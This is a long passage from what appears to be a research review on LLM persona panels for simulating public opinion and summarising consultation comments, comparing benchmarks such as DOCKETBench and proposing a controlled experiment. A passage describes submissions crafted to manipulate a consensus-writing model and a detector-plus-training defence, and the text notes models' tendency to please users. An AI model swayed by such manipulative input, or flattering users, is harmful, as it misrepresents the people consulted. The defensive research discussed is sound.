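Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that the failures of simulated people are tractable. The problems they list include simulations that represent many groups but make each one uniform, models' tendency to please the user, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. They expect progress from richer descriptions of individuals, training on social science data, direct changes to a model's internal representations, and prompts that ask the model to predict how people will answer instead of answering as one of them.

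Anthis and colleagues cite a study of 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. This is good evidence that models can predict averages, but an average effect can be right even if the simulated people are far too alike. They acknowledge that predictions were substantially worse for particular groups than for whole populations.

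Later results support some of their proposals more than others. They suggested varying a person's general traits widely and keeping the details consistent with them. Bang and colleagues' similar method worked better than adding noise. Training on survey data has been less successful at restoring variety. In Ziaei's tests, it raised one model's accuracy from 50 to 58 per cent but lowered its spread from 0.64 to 0.50 of the human level. For another model, a training reward designed to match the distribution of human answers reduced the spread from 0.73 to 0.21.

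Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect misportrayal and flattening to persist while models learn mainly from online text with the present training objectives. The base Llama model's wide spread of answers suggests that learning from online text does not inevitably cause flattening. However, a wide spread does not show that the answers reflect how members of a group see themselves, so the problem of misportrayal remains.

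For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding possibilities matters more than avoiding errors. In one such use, described in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents agreed with one another too much, but they ranked 22 questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, and anticipated group differences on three of the four dimensions tested. A council could use personas before a consultation to find unclear questions or draft a list of likely objections.

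## Tests of persona panels against real people and real comments

A persona panel that fails to match a survey could still produce useful text, so a more direct test is to show its output to real people or compare it with real comments. These two tests have given different results so far. Real partisans liked text that simulated partisans had helped to write, but comments written by a panel of personas did not closely resemble those of real commenters.

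### Text that partisans prefer

The most favourable results come from Plurals, the library for building groups of personas. Ashkinaze and colleagues used it in six case studies, three of them randomised experiments on whether a simulated focus group of liberal or conservative personas improves a text. Real liberals or conservatives, sampled online, chose the focus group's text over text from a single plain prompt in 75 per cent of trials, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The focus groups also did better than a prompt that told the model to reason step by step, so extra reasoning by a single model probably doesn't explain the gain.

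This is good evidence that political personas can change a text in ways that partisans notice and like. But a text can appeal to a group without being faithful to what its members said. One use Ashkinaze and colleagues have in mind is helping a housing group write the most effective message in favour of a homeless shelter. Such a message could persuade conservatives without reporting anything they had written, and it might work best if it left out their strongest objection.

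Suppose the 40 opponents of the town-centre closure have to choose between two summaries of their views. One says that 25 people fear a loss of trade, ten say disabled people will lose access and five object on grounds of liberty. The other says that the council is putting ideology before families and small shops. Many opponents might prefer the second, although none of them wrote that. It would then get a high preference score for saying what its readers like to hear.

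### Seven stakeholders comment on 558 rules

Spangher and colleagues compared personas with real comments in DOCKETBench, a benchmark they built from their dataset of comments on US federal regulations. It covers 558 dockets, the files in which an agency keeps a proposed rule and the comments on it. Each proposal has between 5 and 100 provisions, which are single requirements, permissions or prohibitions. The comments contain 43,371 different claims about these provisions. Near-identical comments count once, so 50,000 copies of a letter have no more influence than one.

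The models received the provisions without the comments and had to predict the claims commenters would make. In the persona condition, Spangher and colleagues ran each model once with each of seven personas and pooled the claims. The personas were an industry representative, a labour union, an advocacy group, an expert organisation, a government body, a law firm and an individual.

Software then found up to three real claims closest in meaning to each generated claim. GPT-4o mini judged whether each pair made the same point, took opposite sides, were merely related or had nothing in common. Only pairs that made the same point counted as matches. The table shows the number of claims and the resulting validity and coverage. The first figure in each cell is for the plain prompt and the second is for the seven personas together.

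| Model | Claims per docket | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26 → 99 | 20.5% → 21.0% | 27.0% → 53.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47 → 151 | 19.6% → 19.8% | 40.4% → 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 52 → 166 | 18.1% → 20.3% | 37.8% → 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54 → 30 | 30.3% → 32.5% | 33.3% → 45.6% |

With personas, coverage rose by 12 to 27 percentage points across four models, while validity rose by at most 2.2 points. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, generated over five times as many claims with personas, but the main results include its validity and coverage only for the plain prompt. All five models are more than a year old.

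With the plain prompt, GPT-5 mini produced about 8 claims per docket that matched a real one and 39 that didn't. With personas, it produced 27 that matched and 124 that didn't. To get the higher coverage, an official would have to read more than three times as many claims that no commenter had made. The number of matches also more than tripled, but coverage rose by less than half, so many of the extra matches probably repeated real points that the personas had already found.

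Many of the unmatched claims were still relevant. About 63 per cent of the claims by GPT-5 mini's personas were on the same topic as a real claim but made a different point, and only 11 per cent had no real claim close to them. Real commenters also make points that nobody else makes. DOCKETBench doesn't give a validity score for a real commenter judged against the others, so it isn't clear how far 20 per cent falls below a human standard.

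The pooling also gave the law-firm persona more influence on the result than the individual or advocacy-group personas. Spangher and colleagues assigned the seven personas the same nominal weight but didn't limit how much each could write. The law-firm persona typically wrote 15 to 30 claims per docket, while the individual and advocacy-group personas wrote 10 to 20. In the full dataset, individuals sent about 7.7 million comments and law firms about 4,000.

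### More claims or better claims?

The comparison is between seven persona calls and one plain call. Seven plain calls would also have produced more claims than one, and in this benchmark each extra claim has up to three more chances to match a real one. Spangher and colleagues attribute most of the gain in coverage to the number of claims, since four of the five models wrote three to six times as many with personas.

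They also asked for a fixed number of claims per docket, from 5 to 25 for every model and up to 50 for two of them. The validity of the claims changed by less than 0.4 points across these limits, so the models' low validity isn't a result of writing too much. At equal numbers of claims, personas were somewhat better than the plain prompt at picking the provisions that people had commented on, though this is much easier than making the right point about a provision. The results at equal numbers don't include the personas' coverage of real claims, so they can't show whether personas find more real points or only write more.

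A rough calculation shows how much could depend on this. Suppose a docket's personas write N claims, d of which match a particular real claim, and the operator keeps a random sample of m. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the chance that the sample still covers the real claim is

chance = 1 − C(N − d, m) ÷ C(N, m)

GPT-5 mini's personas wrote about 151 claims per docket, compared with 47 for the plain prompt. If only one of the 151 matches a given real claim, a random sample of 47 has a 31 per cent chance of including that match. If this were true of every real claim the personas covered, their coverage would fall from 58.7 per cent to about 18 per cent in such a sample, compared with 40.4 per cent for the plain prompt. With three matches for each covered claim, coverage would be about 40 per cent, the same as with the plain prompt. The personas would cover more than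 the plain prompt only if they typically made each real point four times or more. Spangher and colleagues have released the claims for each persona, so a researcher could work out the actual figure.

The results for Llama 3.3 70B are the best evidence that personas can do more than add volume. With personas, the model wrote only about half as many claims, yet its coverage rose from 33 to 46 per cent. The number of its claims that matched a real one fell from about 5,200 to 3,300, so the matching claims must either have covered a wider range of real claims or been more concentrated in dockets with few comments, where each match adds more to coverage. The first explanation would favour persona panels, because it would mean that the model repeated itself with the plain prompt but not with personas. The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

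### What the personas did not change

The generated comments resembled real ones more closely in framing and style than in content. Under the plain prompt, 72 to 82 per cent of the ways the models framed an argument, such as appealing to the purpose of a law, also appeared in real comments on the same rule. Personas changed the scores for framing and style by less than eight points.

The models' positions and arguments also differed from people's. About 86 per cent of GPT-5 mini's claims recommended modifying the proposal, compared with 44 per cent of people's, and only 5 per cent opposed it, compared with 30 per cent. Sixty per cent of its arguments were about procedure (16 per cent for people), and fewer than 1 per cent drew on personal experience (6 per cent). Spangher and colleagues report that the procedural tone and the preference for amendments persisted when they added personas. A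 persona meant to represent a resident who wants the town-centre closure abandoned might therefore ask for a longer transition period instead.

Spangher and colleagues suggest that the formal language of a proposed rule makes the model write more like lawyers and officials, and that a short persona can't overcome this. They didn't test the idea. If they are right, personas might have more effect in a council consultation written in everyday language.

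### Whose side a model takes

DOCKETBench also measures which commenters a model agrees with. For each kind of commenter,

agreement = pairs making the same point ÷ (pairs making the same point + pairs taking opposite sides)

Pairs of claims that are only related don't count. If a model's claims make the same point as traders' claims in six pairs and the opposite point in four, its agreement with traders is 0.6. The measure leaves out most of the models' claims, because only 21 to 33 per cent made the same point as a real commenter or opposed one.

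In one passage, Spangher and colleagues write that personas shift agreement with each group by "a few points at most". Their full results show larger shifts in the two Llama models. The table gives agreement with labour unions and with all commenters, first for the plain prompt and then for the pooled personas.

| Model | Labour unions | Change | All commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.38 → 0.43 | +0.05 | 0.57 → 0.53 |
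| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 → 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.58 → 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 → 0.56 | −0.05 | 0.66 → 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 → 0.44 | +0.18 | 0.43 → 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 → 0.36 | −0.10 | 0.53 → 0.44 |

The increase for Llama 3.3 70B is too large to attribute to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals (0.19 to 0.33 and 0.35 to 0.53) don't overlap. Elsewhere in the paper, Spangher and colleagues acknowledge shifts of 10 to 18 points for the Llama models on labour. Some shifts for other groups were larger. Llama 3.3 70B's agreement with expert organisations rose by 19 points, and Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with government bodies fell by 20. The three GPT models' agreement with each group shifted by eight points or less.

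Personas can change whose side a model appears to take, but not in a consistent direction. They made one Llama model more favourable to labour and the other less favourable, so an operator who wanted unions treated more fairly could not have predicted which effect personas would have.

Agreement is also hard to interpret for a pooled panel. Suppose one persona argues that the town-centre closure will hurt trade and another argues that it will help. The first agrees with a trader who fears losing business and the second disagrees, so the panel's agreement with that trader is 0.5, even though it includes the trader's view in full. A panel that represents both sides can therefore score lower than a single summary that gives only the trader's side.

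When GPT-5 wrote as a government body, its claims agreed with labour commenters 76 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent when it wrote as an individual. The choice of persona therefore had a large effect on stance. It had almost no effect on content. Across the personas, claims matched those of the corresponding real group 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as chance would predict, and those of other groups 1.03 to 1.07 times as often.

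The paper concludes that the models rarely said what labour unions, advocates or individuals said, but the results in its appendix differ. Averaged over ten runs, each group's share of the real claims that the models matched was within about 4 per cent of what random matching within each docket would produce. An earlier version of this measure had made labour look heavily over-represented, but shuffling the group labels gave a similar figure, and Spangher and colleagues replaced it. On the new measure, the models covered union claims about as often as other groups' claims. However, the models argued against labour more often than against other groups.

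Some of that opposition reflects human opinion. When Spangher and colleagues compared real claims with real claims from other dockets of the same agency, commenters agreed with labour 14 per cent of the time and with the other groups 23 to 36 per cent of the time. The judgements are also unreliable, since four other judge models confirmed only 18 to 33 per cent of the pairs that GPT-4o mini had labelled as opposing, and reclassified most of the rest as merely related. Two further judges reproduced the finding that labour got the least agreement, but not the ranking of the models.

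### Personas drawn from real essayists

The DOCKETBench personas were generic roles, but in *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) based personas on individual writers and used newer models. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 longer ones from 61 *Boston Review* forums. Five models from different companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and sub-arguments (supporting reasons) and judged which arguments substantially overlapped.

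An argument is unique if it overlaps with no other in its group. In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3 per cent of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models' when they received only the question. The study's design accounts for part of this gap. Kim and colleagues used one typical essay from each model, which excluded unusual ones, but did not filter the human essays this way. The newspaper had also invited its writers, probably for variety, whereas ordinary consultation comments repeat one another far more. Still, the high human figure shows that real people can make many arguments nobody else makes, which is relevant to DOCKETBench because it counted a claim against the models if it matched nobody else's.

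Models that were simply asked for variety, without personas, covered many of people's arguments. When Kim and colleagues asked each model for a set of deliberately different essays, the models each covered between 50 and 55 per cent of people's main arguments, and all five together covered 74 per cent. They covered 98 per cent of the arguments made by several people, but only 68 per cent of those made by only one. However, only 48 to 60 per cent of the models' main arguments overlapped with anything a person had written. As with the DOCKETBench panel, much of the added variety consisted of points that no participant had raised.

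In the persona test, the model received a real essayist's main argument, tone and anonymised background, and was told to write as that person. The analysis of sub-arguments covers 62 essayists across 16 debates in which at least three essayists had reached the same conclusion. It therefore tests whether personas bring out the different reasons people have for the same position, an area where simulated groups tend to be too uniform.

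| Essays compared | Unique sub-arguments |
|---|---|
| Different people | 41.0% |
| Five models, plain prompt | 9.1% |
| Five models, asked for variety | 22.9% |
| Five models, all writing as the same essayist | 6.8% |
| One model, writing as different essayists | 18.4% |

A model gave different reasons when the essayist changed, but its essays were less than half as varied as people's. Minimax M2.7 did best on this measure, at 22.2 per cent. The personas' share of the 18.4 per cent is uncertain, because the table has no figure for one model answering the plain prompt several times.

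Another comparison in the same study does control for the number of essays. Each model wrote one plain essay and one persona essay for every essayist, and Kim and colleagues measured how many of people's sub-arguments appeared in each set.

| Model | Plain essays | Persona essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 46.5% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 39.6% | 45.0% |
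| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.8% | 45.8% |

Personas increased every model's coverage, by about five points on average. That is much less than the 12 to 27 points in DOCKETBench, which suggests that most of the DOCKETBench gain may have come from volume, though the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison. When Kim and colleagues pooled the five models' essays and measured overlap in both directions, the result was about the same with personas (42.9 per cent) as without them (43.8 per cent).

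These personas had a great advantage over a party label because the prompt gave the model the writer's actual conclusion, but the model still missed more than half of the writers' reasons. The missed reasons tended to be specific. In one debate about cybersecurity, a human essayist argued that companies could prevent breaches with complex passwords and frequent software updates, while a model wrote about "significant externalities". In the town-centre case, a persona might produce the argument that the closure will harm vulnerable groups but omit the fact that the nearest disabled parking is on the wrong side of a steep hill.

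### What the tests leave out

None of the three tests had a model summarise public comments.

| Test | Personas | The model's material | Output | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Liberals and conservatives | A task | Text for an audience | The audience's choices |
| Spangher and colleagues | Seven stakeholder roles | A proposed rule | Expected comments | Real comments |
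| Kim and colleagues | Individual essayists | A question and the essayist's position | Essays | Real essays |

A persona has a different role in predicting comments than in summarizing them. To predict what people will write, a model must generate the content with only the persona to prompt it. If the model is given the comments, the persona can only affect which points it selects and how it describes them. A model that fails to predict that residents are worried about a steep hill could still report that worry after processing their comments.

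One result in DOCKETBench supports this distinction. Spangher and colleagues gave GPT-5 a few relevant facts taken from public comments on other rules, such as findings from published studies. Its validity rose from 18.1 to 24.7 per cent, more than the 20.3 per cent it reached with personas. They conclude that the models lacked information rather than instructions. But coverage fell from 37.8 to 28.6 per cent when GPT-5 was given the facts.

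The tests could therefore underrate persona panels for summarising. They could also overrate them, because helping a model think of missing arguments is much less useful when it already has all the comments than when it starts with nothing.

The DOCKETBench personas also represent interests rather than parties. Industry and labour often oppose each other, but a law firm or an expert organisation has no fixed place on the left or right. Each persona was a single short prompt, and Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rigorously test what models could do with richer prompts, such as prompts with sample comments from each group. The citizens'-assembly pilot used richer personas, but it measured how they deliberated, not how well they reported what people had said.

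### The missing experiment

A direct test would have partisan personas summarise real comments, merge the summaries and ask the contributors how well the merged summary represents what they wrote. The contributors would have to be reachable, which rules out most old consultations. A council could recruit them when they comment, and ask for their party and their position on the plan only after they finish writing, so that the questions don't influence the comments.

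The comparison also needs controls, so every version in the design below uses the same model, comments and word limit, and all three merges use the same instruction.

| Version | Summaries before the merge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| One plain summary | 1 | Baseline |
| One summary with an instruction to be neutral | 1 | The cheapest remedy |
| Plain summaries, merged | 4 | Effect of extra calls |
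| Summaries by personas with no politics, merged | 4 | Effect of having any persona |
| Two left-wing and two right-wing summaries, merged | 4 | Effect of political standpoints |

The experiment would then run as follows:

1. The researchers shuffle the comments for each call, so that no comment benefits from always coming first.
2. They produce all five versions several times, because a single run could be unusually good or bad.
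3. Each contributor reads the versions in random order, without knowing how the model produced them, and rates how accurately each one represents their own comment.
4. Independent readers check every statement in each version against the comments, and count how many contributors made each point.
5. The researchers compare the ratings separately for supporters and opponents, for each party, and for people with rare or conditional views.

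In the rating question, the researchers should ask whether the summary includes the contributor's point and whether it states the point correctly. If they ask which summary people prefer, they will repeat the Plurals experiments.

Ratings alone are not enough, because contributors know only what they wrote. If a town-centre summary includes all six reasons and an invented objection about ambulances, all 100 residents could still truthfully say that it includes their view. Five people who wrote about liberty might be delighted with a summary that gives their view half the space. The independent check in step 4 would catch both errors.

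An automatic judge would be a cheaper way to rate the summaries, but it might be biased. Kim and colleagues had six automatic evaluators compare essays by people whose main argument others shared with essays whose main argument was unique. All six chose the shared arguments more often, in 59 to 75 per cent of debates, although one result was not statistically significant. When a person and a model had made the same main argument, five of the six chose the model's essay in at least 89 per cent of debates. A judge with these biases could give a merged summary a higher rating for leaving out unusual comments, which are the ones a consultation most easily loses.

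The number of contributors depends on the smallest group of interest. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two versions at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, the approximate number of raters is

n = 7.84 × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ the difference to detect)²

Suppose people rate summaries from 0 to 1, and the differences between their ratings of two versions have a standard deviation of 0.25. Detecting an average improvement of 0.05 takes about 200 raters. If the group that the panel is meant to help makes up a tenth of contributors, the consultation needs about 2,000 contributors. With only the ten residents who want more parking, the smallest detectable improvement would be about 0.22. The experiment would also need several consultations on different subjects, because a panel that works for a traffic scheme may fail on a tax.

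Researchers could start with a cheaper test using DOCKET, which already contains real comments and the claims in them. Models would summarise these comments with and without partisan personas, and researchers would measure the summaries' coverage and validity. This would leave out the contributors' ratings, and DOCKET classifies commenters by type of organisation, not by party. But the test would show whether four partisan summaries cover more of the comments than four plain ones. If they don't, a council could get the same benefit by running the plain prompt four times.

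## Personas built from participants' own words, and methods that need no persona

If a persona is only a party label, the model has to infer what the party's supporters think. A grounded persona replaces some of that inference with evidence, such as one person's interview or survey answers, or the combined answers of a cluster of similar people, as in the citizens'-assembly pilot.

Knowing some of a person's actual preferences can be more useful than knowing whether they are left-wing or right-wing. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained six language models on some of these choices. The models generally predicted the remaining choices more accurately than a rule under which every left-wing volunteer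 chose Lula's proposals and every right-wing volunteer chose Bolsonaro's.

### One agent for each of 1,052 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built an agent for each of 1,052 US adults. Each participant spent about two hours discussing their life and views on social issues with an automated interviewer. They then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

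The researchers created each agent by putting a person's material into the prompt, without the answer to be predicted, and telling the model to answer as that person. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of the table shows each accuracy figure divided by 79.5 per cent, the rate at which participants repeated their own survey answers.

| What the agent knew | Survey answers predicted correctly | Relative to people's own consistency |
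|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported that agents built from interviews matched people's answers 83 per cent as consistently as people matched their own. The figure was 82 per cent for agents built from surveys, 86 for those built from both and 74 for those built from demographics. The newer figures are two to six points higher, and the ranking is much the same.

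Demographic agents are barely more accurate than giving everyone the sample's most common answer, which is right 59.3 per cent of the time. The self-written paragraphs did no better, so using someone's own words is not enough to make a persona good, and it probably also has to contain information that bears on the question. Phrasing mattered little, since agents given bullet-point summaries of the interviews were still 68.7 per cent accurate. Agents given only a fifth of the transcript still reached 67.1 per cent, but that fifth was about 1,300 words long, far more than most people write in a consultation.

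Survey answers also made accuracy more even across ideological groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups was 7.9 points with demographics, 6.9 with interviews alone, 4.5 with surveys alone and 5.2 with both. People's own consistency also differed by 5.2 points. Interviews alone did not narrow the ideological gap significantly, and they widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points.

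Grounding reduced caricature and flattening but did not remove them. With both sources, the spread of the agents' answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87 of the human standard deviation. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, but it was 0.26 among the participants, so the agents were still too consistently partisan. They also predicted choices in the economic games no better than demographic agents did. Several of the researchers have since acquired stakes in companies that develop such simulations, although they collected the data before the companies existed.

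For politicians, public records can replace interviews. Gudiño-Rosero built agents for Swiss lawmakers from their legislative records for 2003 to 2023, had the agents within each party deliberate, and had a model write a statement for the party. The statement reflected more of the party's internal range of views than its press release did on 10 of 12 legislative proposals for the Social Democrats, but on only 3 of 7 for the socially conservative EVP. Press releases are an easy standard to beat, because parties write them partly to project unity.

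The agents also represented some parties better than others. Gudiño-Rosero compared the agents' ratings of party press releases with ratings based on the same lawmakers' later speeches. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats and 0.22 for the right-wing SVP. An operator who builds left-wing and right-wing personas by the same method can therefore still represent one side better than the other.

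### Representatives trained on other people's critiques

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to stand in for individuals at one step of a group decision. Their data came from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion on a political question, a mediator model drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it.

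The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters on 1,828 of these people and tested them on the other 462. The models received the question, the person's opinion and the draft, and wrote the critique on that person's behalf. Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative need not reproduce the person's words, provided the group ends up with an equally acceptable result:

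loss = approval of the statement revised from real critiques − approval of the statement revised from simulated critiques

The trained models caused little or no loss of approval, whether they replaced one participant or the whole group, while untrained models caused a significant loss. However, another model estimated the approval, and no participant read the statements that came from simulated critiques. Jarrett and colleagues say future work needs human validation.

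The measure can also miss omissions, because the mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques. A representative that omitted a person's unusual objection could score as well as one that included it. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The trained 30-billion-parameter model repeated the warning, while the trained 1-billion-parameter model wrote only that it agreed with the draft.

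### Real voices behind the avatars

A persona can also include a participant's own words. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) describe a teaching tool built on voice interviews with 90 people in the United States about the minimum wage and about whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. A student drafts a policy, and GPT-4.1 uses each transcript to predict how strongly that person would support it, from 0 to 100. The screen shows the interviewees as avatars arranged by predicted support, and clicking on one plays 60 to 90 seconds of that person's recorded words.

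In a trial with 44 students, the control group saw how support changed but could not hear why. Students with the full version reported better perspective-taking than the control group, and their policy statements acknowledged more viewpoints. The trial tested learning, not how well a summary represents the interviewees.

The predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82 per cent of the time. This task was easier than predicting views on a new subject, because the interviews covered the same two policies. The model also selects clips that support its prediction, so when the prediction is wrong, a listener may hear a real person seem to defend a position they reject, even though none of the words are invented.

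### What grounding cannot repair

Agents built from participants' own words don't represent people who never took part. Park and colleagues set recruitment quotas and paid each participant $60, yet people without a high-school degree made up 2.3 per cent of their sample against a target of 10.6 per cent. An operator could simulate the missing people from demographics, but that would mean guessing their views, which using participants' own words was meant to avoid.

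Consent is a separate problem. Participants in Park and colleagues' study agreed to academic use of their data, and the researchers have not released the interviews or the agents. A resident who sends the council three lines about parking expects officials to read them, but she has not agreed to let an agent speak for her on housing. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for simulation and reject using them to replace human accountability in decisions.

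Even when personas are accurate, the model still decides how to combine their views. The town-centre council could have an agent that accurately represents each of the 100 commenters, and a moderator could still drop the parking condition when combining their texts. Gudiño-Rosero warns that a statement may hide disagreement from voters by including minority concerns in a single collective voice.

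If the council already has the comments, it can also do without the agents and improve the way the model handles the comments themselves.

### Summarising each contribution before combining

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* tests a method with three steps:

1. The model summarises each speech separately under fixed headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals.
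2. It combines the entries under each of those four headings into a summary of its own.
3. It writes the final summary from the four partial ones.

A shorter version skips step 2. To measure inclusion, a different model reads only the final summary and reconstructs what each speaker said, and software compares the reconstruction with the original speech. Low recall indicates omission, and low precision indicates distortion. Human annotators checked 30 reconstructions and judged 96 per cent accurate.

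The study used five models and 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. When the models summarised a debate in one pass, speakers in the middle usually fared worst, and Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left many of them out entirely. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this pattern.

The three-step method reduced the imbalance in every model. For Claude Sonnet 4, the published regression implies the following scores for the match between speech and reconstruction, where 1 is perfect:

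| Method | First speaker | Speaker in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Three steps | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Representation is more equal partly because the first speaker is represented less fully. The intermediate step also matters, since the regression implies that the shorter version increased the last speakers' advantage for Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

The method did not remove political bias, which is its main weakness. The Claude models' summaries still included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said. A similar advantage could be measured in Phi-4's summaries only with the new methods, because its one-pass summaries had omitted too many speakers from every party. Speakers of languages other than English also remained at a disadvantage in the Claude models' summaries.

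For 100 town-centre comments, the three steps would take 105 model calls, compared with five for a panel of four personas and a merge. The calls are short, though, and they produce a record for each comment, which an official can check. Two-line comments may not need separate headings for issue, position and argument.

### Merging opinions before writing

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, settle what a summary should convey before a model starts writing it:

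1. A model reads each text and records its opinion, such as positive or negative, on each of a fixed list of topics.
2. An algorithm finds the overall set of opinions that disagrees least with the individual texts.
3. A model turns each merged opinion into a sentence, then combines the sentences into a paragraph.

If ω is a possible set of opinions and K₁ to Kₙ are the opinions found in the n texts, step 2 minimises

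D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

where d measures how much ω disagrees with one text and f combines the disagreements. If several sets tie for the lowest value, the algorithm averages them.

The researchers tested this on film reviews, using seven topics such as plot and pacing. They compared it with prompting the model to fuse all the reviews itself. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10. The first figure in each cell is for the fusion prompt and the second is for merged opinions.

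| Model that wrote the summary | Coverage of opinions | Showing where reviewers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.45 → 6.89 | 1.18 → 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.84 → 7.21 | 3.25 → 6.79 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7.09 → 7.03 | 6.68 → 6.63 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 7.17 → 7.13 | 6.36 → 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 → 6.88 | 6.66 → 5.13 |

The method helped the two Llama models considerably and made little difference to the Qwen models. GPT-5 became noticeably worse at showing disagreement, so a council using a strong model might gain nothing from the method. A model scored the summaries, and the only human check was the researchers' own inspection of summaries for 50 films.

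The merging rule can also leave out a minority's view. Suppose 25 residents say the closure will hurt trade and 15 say it will help. If f adds up the disagreements, the total is 15 for "hurt" and 25 for "help", so the algorithm chooses "hurt" and omits the view of the other 15 residents. When no constraint links the topics, this amounts to a majority vote on each one.

For a consultation, the more basic weakness is that a positive or negative label leaves out reasons and conditions. "Yes, if the council adds parking" fits neither label. The operator could instead have the model record each commenter's position, reason and any condition, then count them without merging opposed views. This would produce a table like the one for the 100 town-centre comments, which a model could put into prose.

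### Training a model to follow the majority

A consensus statement should take account of everyone's opinion, but it also has to come down on the right side when most people agree. Gudiño-Rosero studies this problem with data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom, in which some of the texts were altered to manipulate the model instead of stating an opinion. The defence has three parts:

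1. A detector looks for manipulative submissions.
2. The system converts the opinions into a structured form.
3. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, trains it to respect a majority rule fixed in advance.

A classifier judged whether each statement sided with the human majority. Without the defence, manipulation was widely effective, especially when opinion was almost evenly split. The full defence substantially reduced the number of statements on the wrong side and did better than the alternatives tested.

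Its main weakness for summarising is that the majority test checks only the direction of opinion. "Residents support the closure" would pass with 60 supporters and 40 opponents, even if the statement gave no reasons. The result also depends on whether the operator counts the ten conditional supporters, because there is no majority without them.

### What a simulated partisan adds when the comments are at hand

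Each of these methods takes its content from the contributions. A simulated partisan can help with a summary by pointing out a comment the model would otherwise overlook. It can also introduce points that nobody made, which are errors in a summary but may be useful in other tasks.

Personas can bring missing viewpoints into a live discussion. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues built personas from clusters of answers to a Dutch climate consultation with more than 12,000 participants. After each round of an online discussion, a model chose a persona whose view was missing, looked up evidence and presented that persona's objections to the group. In the comparison condition, the model summarised the discussion and looked for common ground.

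With the missing personas, fewer people moved further in the direction their group already favoured, but people were not significantly more likely to move the other way. Only 16 students took part, in four groups, so the result is promising but preliminary. The study also used personas grounded in a consultation and did not test personas based on party labels alone.

Another use of personas is to anticipate objections before a consultation opens, when there are no comments to read. The DOCKETBench experiment is a fair test of this, although its personas represented stakeholders rather than partisans. A council could treat the personas' output as a list of questions to investigate, and discard any that prove irrelevant.

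| Use of simulated people | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Summarising public comments as partisans, then merging | No direct test found |
| Checking a draft summary for omissions | No direct test found |
| Anticipating objections | Tested with stakeholder personas, but most of their claims did not match a real one |
| Raising missing views in a discussion | Small trial by Xia and colleagues, with grounded personas |
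| Making a text appeal to one side | Tested successfully with real partisans |

Partisan personas are better suited to checking a draft than to writing one, because the operator can verify what they report. The operator numbers the comments and gives them to each persona along with the draft. The persona lists every point the draft omits or weakens, citing the number of a comment that makes it. The operator reads the cited comments before changing the draft. An invented objection, such as the one about ambulances, would fail this check.

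A persona's political slant does less harm here than in a summary, since it affects which omissions the persona reports but doesn't reach the reader directly. It still limits the search, because nothing in a standard political persona specifically prompts the model to look for the parking condition.

The council could also skip the personas and have a model compare each comment with the draft, which takes one short call per comment. With a million comments, the council might group similar ones first and check a few from each group. Partisan checkers would be worth adding only if they found real omissions that this comparison missed.
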